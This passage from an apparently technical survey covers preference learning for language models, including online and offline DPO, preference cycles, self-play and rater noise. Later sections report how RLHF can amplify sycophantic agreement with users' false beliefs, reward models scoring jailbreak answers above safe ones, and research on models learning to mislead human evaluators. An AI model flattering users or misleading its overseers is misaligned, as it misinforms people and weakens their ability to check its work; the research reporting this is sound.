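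This "online" method resembles a single round of iterated DPO, because the team did not sample again as the policy changed. Each online pair also consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries, while the offline pairs were not selected this way, so some of the online method's lead may come from the larger quality gap within its pairs.

Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence against several explanations for the gap between online and offline DPO. Using nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO barely helped, so the benefit does not seem to come simply from more samples making optimisation easier. Online DPO also improved an offline policy when every comparison came from the supervised model, so the reward model did not need a wider range of data. Both methods used the same kind of KL regularisation, so differences in regularisation are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

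They propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can find a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and training against it limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies. In line with this, separate reward models predicted held-out labels better than policies did. Reward models much smaller than the policy also chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy.

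If this is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where scoring is no easier than generating. One test asked for two-word summaries, and online DPO added at most about one percentage point to the offline policy's win rate. The other replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a single reference summary. Anyone who could score summaries perfectly by this measure would have to know the reference, and could then copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

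The theory predicts these results, but so do other theories. Short responses reduce coverage problems. In the earlier example, the χ² divergence was 0.01 per token. Over independent tokens, χ² divergence compounds, while KL divergence adds up, so the total χ² divergence for T tokens is 1.01ᵀ − 1. That is 0.05 for the five-token limit in the two-word test and 0.69 for the usual limit of 53 tokens. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the reference summary, so it may have been a poor scorer. The offline pairs in that test were also the best and worst of 25 summaries from the starting policy, so a second round had less to add.

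Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) pose the most direct challenge in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They prove that a policy can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to produce right ones. It can rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ in implied reward, while the total probability of right answers rises by a factor of at most e^{δ/β}. When δ = β, this factor is about 2.7, so a model that initially solves a problem once in a billion attempts could learn to rank every right answer above every wrong one and still solve the problem at most about 2.7 times in a billion.

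Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A policy based on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model never generated a valid route, yet it picked the valid one in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Difficulty with generation therefore does not explain why policies usually predict labels less accurately than reward models.

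The paper's explanation is that policies depend more on exact wording than separate reward models do. Raising the probability of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning but different words. In an experiment with responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, both policies and reward models ranked the original wording perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models remained perfect, while the policies were right only about 2% of the time. With real chat data, policies did worse than reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but about as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

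This undermines part of the evidence that Swamy and colleagues cite, the lower accuracy of policies as judges. It does not refute their claim about the search for a good policy, because Razin and colleagues did not compare online with offline training. It also suggests a simpler explanation that, like theirs, does not involve fresh labels. A separate reward model may generalise better to new wording, and on-policy sampling may pass that advantage on to the policy.

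### When other models' responses work better

*Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that a policy learning from its own responses is limited by what it can already produce. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025) found that this limit can outweigh the benefits of on-policy data. They ran two rounds of DPO on several models, using either the model's own responses or stored responses from a public dataset. The same fixed scorer labelled both. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, in percentage points.

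| Model and stage | Own responses | Stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first round | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, after a round on stored responses | +12.8 | +0.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, first round | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on stored responses | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on its own responses | +5.5 | +8.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, first round | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Zephyr reached its highest win rate, 33.3%, when it trained on stored responses first and its own responses second, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses. Stored responses worked better than on-policy ones for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B at every stage, but win rates for those models and Phi-2 were so low that small differences mean little.

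Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs varied responses first, to learn what the scorer favours, and good ones later. To separate the effects of variety and quality from that of on-policy sampling, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. Training on these responses added 5.4 points in the first round, but 8.6 when it followed a round on stored responses. So another model's responses can also become more useful as training proceeds.

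One suggested test for choosing the training data is to have the scorer compare the policy's responses with the stored ones. At the start, Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round on stored responses. The source with more wins was usually the better one to train on. An exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses, when it won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from the stored data. The order of rounds can also lower performance. With the SLiC loss, moving Llama 3 from stored responses to its own cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

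Some methods succeed without using the policy's responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trains OLMo 2 7B on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the other. No person or scorer compared the two. The result matched training on OLMo 2's own preference data, which required much stronger models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next version, also finds that a large contrast between the two responses is critical for DPO, and that such pairs work best when combined with pairs judged by GPT. The approach does not always transfer. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from single combinations of Qwen3 models changed average benchmark scores by between −1.0 and +1.6 points across four settings.

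Contrast and quality do not explain every result either, and the match between responses and policy seems to matter in its own right. In *CroCo*, training on aya-3B's responses helped aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but it gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from aya-3B's.

Mixing on-policy and stored responses often works better than using either alone. Li and Khashabi (2025) compared them in *SIMPLEMIX*, using a fixed reward model and equal numbers of pairs. The on-policy responses came from the starting model and were not refreshed during training. With Llama 3.1 8B, on-policy responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher than stored ones on maths and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. These categories are small parts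 of one benchmark, so the differences between tasks are tentative. An equal mixture did best overall. With Tülu 3, it reached a win rate of 20.6%, against 15.2% for on-policy responses alone and 14.2% for stored ones alone.

The equal mixture resembles Ross and Bagnell's remedy for poor coverage. A smaller share of on-policy responses can also be enough if the fixed source is good. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, replacing 10% of the data with on-policy responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the original preferred responses were of high quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Doubling the on-policy share did not help further in either case.

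## When no reward function fits the comparisons

Every scorer in these experiments gives each response a single number, and most of the guarantees assume that raters' choices come from such numbers too. For a reward model, realizability requires that a true reward r* explain the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula and that the class of reward models contain r*. The first condition fails if no set of scores fits people's preferences, and the second fails if suitable scores exist but the network cannot represent them.

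The regret bound still holds under either failure, so the average prediction loss still approaches the hindsight loss ε_N. That loss may be high, however, and it depends on which responses the policies sampled. The bound on lost value no longer applies if r* does not exist, because it is defined by the reward model's errors relative to r*.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scores can reproduce this, since A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. Someone who knew the three probabilities could predict the labels with an average loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611. A Bradley–Terry model may get closer to this loss or further from it, depending on which pairs are in the data.

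| Pairs of different responses in the data | Best score for A | Best score for B | Best score for C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B only | 0.847 | 0 | Undetermined | 0.611 |
| A with B, and B with C | 0.847 | 0 | −0.847 | 0.611 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the last row, the best fit does no better than guessing. Raising A's score slightly would improve the predictions for A against B but worsen those for C against A by the same amount. In the second row, the model fits the data perfectly, yet it predicts that raters would prefer A to C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

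Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the KL divergence between the raters' true preference probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If some set of scores fits every pair, the weights stop mattering once there is enough data. If no scores do, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong, and in on-policy collection the policy sets the weights.

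In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues constructed preferences that no scores could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the best available ones, but the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average. The error was 2.8 points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model.

### Refitting on the latest batch or on everything

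The cycle also affects the choice between pooling and using only the latest labels. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, β is 0.2, and every round has plenty of labels.

If developers refit only on the latest batch, the equal scores are unstable. A small imbalance between the responses grows by a factor of about 2.3 per round until the policies cycle through the three responses. A policy that mostly answers A produces comparisons in which C beats A, so the next reward model ranks C first and the next policy mostly answers C. C loses to B, so the policy after that mostly answers B, which loses to A. Each policy gives its main response 98.2% of the time, the previous policy's main response 1.8% and the next policy's only 0.03%. Every policy beats its predecessor in about 69% of comparisons, so a developer who tested each version only against the one before would see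 steady improvement, even though the fourth policy is the same as the first.

The rotation needs large batches, because only about one pair in 2,000 compares the current favourite with its successor. With a few hundred labels per round, the policy could stay on one response for a long time.

Refitting on all the comparisons stops the rotation. The imbalance eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, the three scores converge to the same value, and the policy returns to the reference policy. Training is therefore stable here, but the reward model provides no useful signal for improving the policy.

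Prediction loss ranks the two methods in the opposite order. On pairs of different responses, the rotating reward models have an average loss of 0.62, while the best fixed model has a loss of 0.693. The rotating learner has negative regret because it changes along with the data and a fixed model cannot. A regret bound on prediction loss therefore doesn't show that the policies are improving or even converging.

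### Raters with different tastes

A single reward function can also fail to fit the comparisons even when every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the raters score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference. On average, the raters prefer A to B 69% of the time, and B to C equally often. Scores that fit these two pairs imply that the raters prefer A to C 83% of the time, but they actually do so 74% of the time.

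Pooling raters can create cycles too. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with scores of 3, 0 and −3 from first to last, the combined raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 64% of the time. Mixing raters who each have a fixed ranking cannot produce the 70% cycle, because any single ranking matches at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so the three rates can average at most two thirds. A stronger cycle requires raters who judge different pairs by different standards.

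Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed the effect of fitting a single score to labels from raters with different preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. If every pair of responses is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here is a response's average chance of beating the others.

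For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses D-E-F and 40% rank them E-F-D. A majority prefers D to each of the others. But D wins 60% of its comparisons on average and E wins 70%, because everyone prefers E to F. The fitted model puts E above D by 0.31.

That ranking depends on F being in the data. F gets a low score, so with β = 0.2 and a uniform reference policy, the next policy produces F less than 0.1% of the time. Nearly all the new pairs therefore compare D with E, and refitting on them alone puts D above E by about 0.41. Pooling them with the old pairs only delays the switch. On-policy collection has changed which response the reward model scores highest, even though the raters' preferences stayed the same and the first fit had no sampling error.

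Neither ranking reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by one unit for each of the 80% of users who are well off and raises it by ten units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning them then raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but users prefer leaving them out by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match that ranking if hidden context acts like random noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

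They also tested the effect on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion applied. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

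| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the hidden criteria conflict. Judging responses by the bottom of that range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The method uses the same comparisons as before, so it needs no new labels.

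### Keeping track of who gave the label

If mixed raters cause the problem, developers could try to separate them, but anonymous comparisons may not contain enough information to do so. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. Each response then wins half its comparisons, as if nobody had any preference. Full rankings would reveal the two groups, because B would always come second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses.

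The prospects are better when developers know who gave each label. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a model in which all users share a set of learned features φ(x, y), but each user i weighs them differently:

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

In each round, the learner refits the shared features and every user's weights on all the choices so far, then samples responses from a policy tailored to the next user. Kang again measures regret by the shortfall in the top-ranked response's reward, now for each user. Total regret stays bounded if the users are diverse enough that their weights together span every direction in the shared features that could change someone's best response. Otherwise, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least as fast as log T.

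Differences between raters, which prevent a single shared score from fitting everyone's choices, therefore help to identify the features when the learner knows who is choosing. But this approach restores realizability by assuming that each user's choices follow the model above, with a clear margin between the best response and the rest. Kang also notes that experiments have given mixed results on whether personalised methods beat ordinary ones. A developer who needs one policy for everybody still has to decide how to combine the users' rewards.

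### How often cycles occur in real labels

There is little direct evidence on whether preferences among individual responses form cycles, because testing for a cycle takes many judgements of the same pairs, and people building preference datasets usually collect labels on new pairs instead. Some labelling formats also rule out cycles within one rater's answers. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked several outputs at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

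Most of the human evidence concerns whole models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which users had compared 20 models. Its rankings mostly agreed with the site's own, but one method found cycles, including one among three weaker models. If the conversations were spread evenly over the 190 possible pairs, each pair would have about 174 votes, and its win rate would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. Models of similar quality could easily form a cycle by chance.

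*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also examined Chatbot Arena votes and found that users preferred GPT-4 to every other model in the study, but that the votes violated stronger conditions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. Votes can violate this without forming a cycle. This can happen in the example where half the raters are indifferent, if their indifference varies from pair to pair. A clear overall winner is therefore weak evidence that a single score per model fits the votes.

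The same question arises for AI judges, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) includes it in its tests of language models that judge long answers. Any rate of cycles needs a baseline, because a judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. A count of cycles does not by itself separate lasting cyclic preferences from random error. A later section takes up this problem.

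Disagreement between raters can also produce cycles by chance. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates how often this would happen if raters ranked responses at random. With three raters and three responses, majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18, and the chance rises with the number of responses. Real raters agree more than random rankings would, which lowers the chance, but a policy can produce far more than three responses.

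The usual tests for cycles assume that preferences have none and look for evidence against that, so a small dataset will nearly always pass. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find cycles is therefore not evidence that there are none. Toyoda's test instead assumes that there is a cycle and looks for evidence against it. If raters split 55 to 45 on each of three pairs, in an order without a cycle, the test needs about 420 labels per pair to confirm the order at the 5% level.

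Another approach is to test whether reward models predict labels better when they can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds that one response beats another into a difference of two scores and a cyclic term. For the 70% cycle, all the scores would be zero and the cyclic term would be 0.847 for each winning pair. This split improved a reward model based on Gemma 2B by 1.23% on RewardBench 2. The small gain suggests that single scores capture most of what RewardBench 2 measures, though the benchmark may contain few cases where people's preferences would form a cycle.

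### Self-play without a score

The three-response cycle has no best response, but it does have a policy that nothing beats. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins half its comparisons against any opponent, whereas one that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this the goal of training. Let W(π, π′) be the chance that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. The minimax winner is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

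$$\pi_{\mathrm{MW}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; W(\pi,\pi')$$

A minimax winner always exists if policies can randomise, and no policy beats it more than half the time. If one response beats every other, the minimax winner always gives that response. In the example with D, E and F, it chooses D, the majority's favourite, while the Borda count chooses E.

Training finds the winner through self-play. In round t, the loss of any policy π is its chance of losing to the current policy π_t, minus one half:

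$$\ell_t(\pi) = W(\pi_t,\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A no-regret method then uses these losses to choose the next policy. The original proof begins with two players that each run such a method, because their average strategies are known to approach a minimax solution. Because preferences are symmetric, two identical players make the same moves in every round, so one player is enough.

With one player, the argument takes only a few steps. A policy wins half its comparisons against itself, so the learner's own loss ℓ_t(π_t) is always zero. Its regret is therefore the largest total advantage that any fixed policy would have had over π₁, …, π_T. Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of these at random and answers with it. Dividing by the number of rounds gives

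$$\max_{\pi} W(\pi,\bar\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}$$

As the average regret goes to zero, no policy can beat π̄ more than about half the time. DAgger's argument also bounds the learner by its average regret. Here, though, the loss measures how the policy compares with other policies instead of how well a model predicts labels, so the guarantee applies directly to the policy and doesn't require a reward function.

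For single responses, one suitable update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, W(y,\pi_t)\big)$$

where η sets the step size and W(y, π_t) is the chance that y beats a response from the current policy. This is like training against a reward model that changes every round. With K possible responses, the bound of Swamy and colleagues implies that no policy beats π̄ with probability above 1/2 + 4√(log K/T). For the three-response cycle, that is 54.2% after 10,000 rounds. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same figure would take about 49 million rounds. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

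Swamy and colleagues suggest that ordinary iterated RLHF or DPO might also reach the winner on average if it updates often enough with on-policy labels. The rotating policies above do average to one third for each response, but this is because the example is symmetric. When the three preferences differ in strength, large jumps between favourites need not average to the winner.

The method has several costs:

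- It ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the minimax winner never mentions the grants, since 80% of users prefer to leave them out.
- The guarantee covers the average of the policies, and each policy on its own may keep moving around the cycle. Deploying the average means storing many versions and drawing one at random. Swamy and colleagues note that a different no-regret method can make the last policy converge.
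- The simplest version needs to know how every response would fare against the current policy. In practice, labels cover only sampled responses, so poor coverage remains a problem.

Developers could collect fewer fresh judgements by training a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner. Wu and colleagues extend their analysis of greedy sampling to such a model. Each new policy is the equilibrium of the game that the fitted model defines, with a KL penalty for both players. Regret again grows only as log T. The result allows cyclic preferences, but the class of preference models must still contain the true one. The bound also has a factor of e^{1/β}, which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

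Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. When the combined preferences of three groups of raters formed a cycle, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training against a continually updated reward model usually settled on one option. When a true reward determined the labels, self-play learned at least as fast as the reward model. When the team flipped some labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because it has no reward model to average out errors. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance, which is further evidence that fresh labels help, at least in control tasks.

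### When a reward exists but the model cannot express it

Realizability can also fail when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but the network is too limited to represent the reward or the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares methods in this case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Its version of RLHF fits the reward model once, to pairs from the reference policy.

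| | Reward class contains r* | Reward class does not contain r* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π* | RLHF and DPO both find π* | DPO finds π*; RLHF may do worse |
| Policy class does not contain π* | RLHF finds the best policy in its class; DPO may do worse, even online | No general winner |

RLHF does worse than DPO when the reward model is too weak, because the policy then optimises the wrong scores. When the policy is too weak, RLHF still learns the right reward and searches for the policy with the highest value under it. DPO instead searches for the policy whose implied reward best predicts the labels, and that policy may not have the highest value. Shi and colleagues give an example where online DPO also misses the highest-value policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss closer to the true objective.

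On-policy data can help in the bottom-right cell. If the policies and reward models can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO give equally good policies, but Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both. The result of Pukdee and colleagues suggests that this is because a limited model has to make errors somewhere, and on-policy sampling puts more weight on pairs that the current policy produces.

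Suppose responses have one, two or three paragraphs, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, but the reward model can only add a fixed amount per paragraph. The reference policy writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and β is 0.5.

| | Reward per paragraph | One paragraph | Two paragraphs | Three paragraphs | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 49% | 49% | 2% | 1.00 |
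| RLHF or offline DPO | 1.65 | 2% | 47% | 52% | 0.65 |
| Online DPO, once settled | 0.65 | 19% | 70% | 10% | 1.39 |

Offline pairs mostly compare one paragraph with two, so the model learns that longer is better, and the policy makes responses too long and ends up worse than it began. Online DPO collects more pairs that compare two paragraphs with three, which lower the reward for length. Its value is close to the best that this class allows, though an unrestricted policy would reach 1.66. Refitting repeatedly on all the comparisons settles at the same point as online DPO. Refitting only on the latest batch swings between favouring long and short responses, because each fit overcorrects for the last. A reward model refitted on on-policy labels would also learn to value length less, so the benefit is not specific to DPO.

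Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model as the simulated rater and freezing layers to weaken the policy or the learned reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were weakened, which they attribute to its reward model being more restricted than its policy. The experiments were small and used three random seeds.

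They expect policies to fall short more often than reward models of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy must also account, at every token, for how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. This favours RLHF, as does limited data. If only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model can reach a squared error of about (k log d)/n from n comparisons, while DPO's error in their example is about d/n. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about three times as many comparisons.

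## When raters are inconsistent

Even if a true reward exists and the reward model can represent it, raters can pick the wrong response. DAgger's cost guarantee is useful only if the expert gives the same, correct answer whenever the same question comes up. Learning from comparisons requires less consistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a rater who prefers A to B 90% of the time compares them twice, the two answers will conflict 18% of the time. This does no harm, because the 90% rate shows how far apart the two scores are. Other influences on the choice, such as a lapse of attention or a liking for long answers, do cause harm.

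### How often raters agree

People often disagree about which response is better. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four possible answers and all agreed on 39.2% of items, which works out to about 57% agreement between any two raters. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowdworkers to judge pairs from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. Their choices matched the published labels 56.1% of the time.

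Earlier figures were similar or somewhat higher. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 77% agreement between researchers and paid labelers in early work on language models. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs. They chose opposite winners in only 4.5%, and most disagreements were about whether the responses were tied.

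Fewer studies test whether raters agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the difference may be chance. If each person has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with a fixed probability, 68% self-agreement implies a probability of 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate may overstate the noise, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a disagreement.

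Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales for cases where the same person rated nearly identical items. In one dataset, PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these cases. One rater scored the same short greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a rater has no preference to measure, but that the interface forces an answer anyway.

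Agreement can also be very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted κ of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons, where κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. However, its developers had already removed outlying labels and the samples with the most disagreement, which raised κ.

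### Random flips

Suppose raters give the opposite of their intended label with probability η. If they truly prefer one response with probability P, the labels show

$$\tilde P = P + (1-2P)\,\eta$$

*ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO's best fit reproduces this distorted probability instead of the true one. A flip rate of 20% is plausible, since it matches the estimate from the three-day test and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise above 20% in many preference datasets. The table shows the effect on a policy with β = 0.5 when the reference policy gives the better response 20% of the time.

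| True preference | Preference in the labels | True score gap | Learned score gap | Better response, clean labels | Better response, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 36.0% | 28.8% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 95.3% | 66.9% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 99.96% | 78.8% |

The better response still wins each pair, but the policy stays too close to the reference policy. However unequal two responses are, the better one gets at most 80% of the labels, which limits the gap learned from a single pair to 1.39. Lowering β could correct one row but not all three, because the gap shrinks by about 40% in the first row and 70% in the last.

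This uneven shrinkage also makes the labels violate the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time, they should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. Flips change the three rates to 74%, 74% and 79%. Scores that fit the first two predict 89% for the third, so realizability fails even though the true preferences fit a reward exactly.

Flips also slow learning, because the number of labels needed to tell which response raters prefer grows roughly with the inverse square of the preference's distance from 50%. If flips lower a preference from 90% to 74%, detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

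Wu measured the loss of scale by swapping labels at random in the helpfulness and harmlessness data. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between winning and losing responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. Accuracy on unaltered test labels was much less sensitive, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the loss of scale. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

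### Systematic errors

A rater can give stable answers that are wrong. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again, their scores never changed by more than one point, but different raters agreed only weakly. Preferences can follow the same pattern as these similarity ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists common biases in preference data, including tendencies to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent answers that are wrong.

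Suppose raters judge by r* + b, where b(x, y) is the bias for or against a response. With enough labels, the reward model learns r* + b. If π̃ is the optimal policy for that reward, the earlier decomposition of lost value gives

$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r^*}(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[b] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b]$$

The limit on the loss is the extra bias that the trained policy's responses attract, and it does not shrink with more data.

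Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either correct it or agree. Correcting it earns 1 more in true reward, but raters add 1.2 to a response that agrees, so they choose agreement 55% of the time. If the reference policy corrects and agrees equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy agrees 88% of the time. Its true regularised value is 0.09, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy and 0.93 for the best policy. If raters had no bias but flipped 20% of their labels at random, the trained policy's value would be only about 0.001 below the best, given enough labels.

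More rounds of collection bring the reward model closer to r* + b, which includes the raters' bias b. The hindsight loss doesn't reveal this bias, because a reward model can fit a consistent bias as well as it fits a true preference.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this effect. Training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when the starting policy's agreeing responses have a higher average of exp(reward/β) than its responses that correct the user. A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement, so agreement may not increase even if raters favour it in most pairs.

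To see how often this happens, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. When the team picked the highest-scoring of several responses, increasing the number of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment measured reward models instead of raters, so some of the bias could have arisen in training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of human labels too, in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs. It also mentions an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

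It can be hard to tell bias from noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated harmfulness inconsistently on a scale from 0 to 100 gave scores 13 points lower on average than more consistent raters. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a bias towards permissiveness. But random answers would average about 50, so noise alone would also lower the scores of very harmful prompts.

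### Why on-policy labels can get worse

On-policy collection gives the rater new responses to judge but doesn't fix the rater's weaknesses. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about iterated DPO and adds that more data is unlikely to determine what people really prefer. The new responses can also be harder to judge than the old ones.

As the policy improves and its responses become less varied, raters find them harder to tell apart. Over Meta's 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called negligibly different, or could not decide between, rose sharply. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of labels correctly when raters had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% for those close pairs. The prompts also became more complex over the same period, so better responses may not be the only cause. Bai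 and colleagues saw a similar decline in accuracy on newer data.

Mislabeling close pairs harms a reward model more than mislabeling clear ones. Wu swapped all the labels in either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps (the close pairs) or the 30% with the largest (the clear pairs). For the smaller reward model, swapping the close pairs reversed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. Swapping half of all labels at random reversed 44%. Real raters would not get every close pair wrong, so this test is harsher than ordinary noise.

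Systematic errors grow for a different reason. On-policy labels can correct the score of an overrated response only if raters notice its faults. If raters miss the faults too, every new label supports the high score, and training makes similar responses more common.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training rewards. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, using PPO against a fixed scorer.

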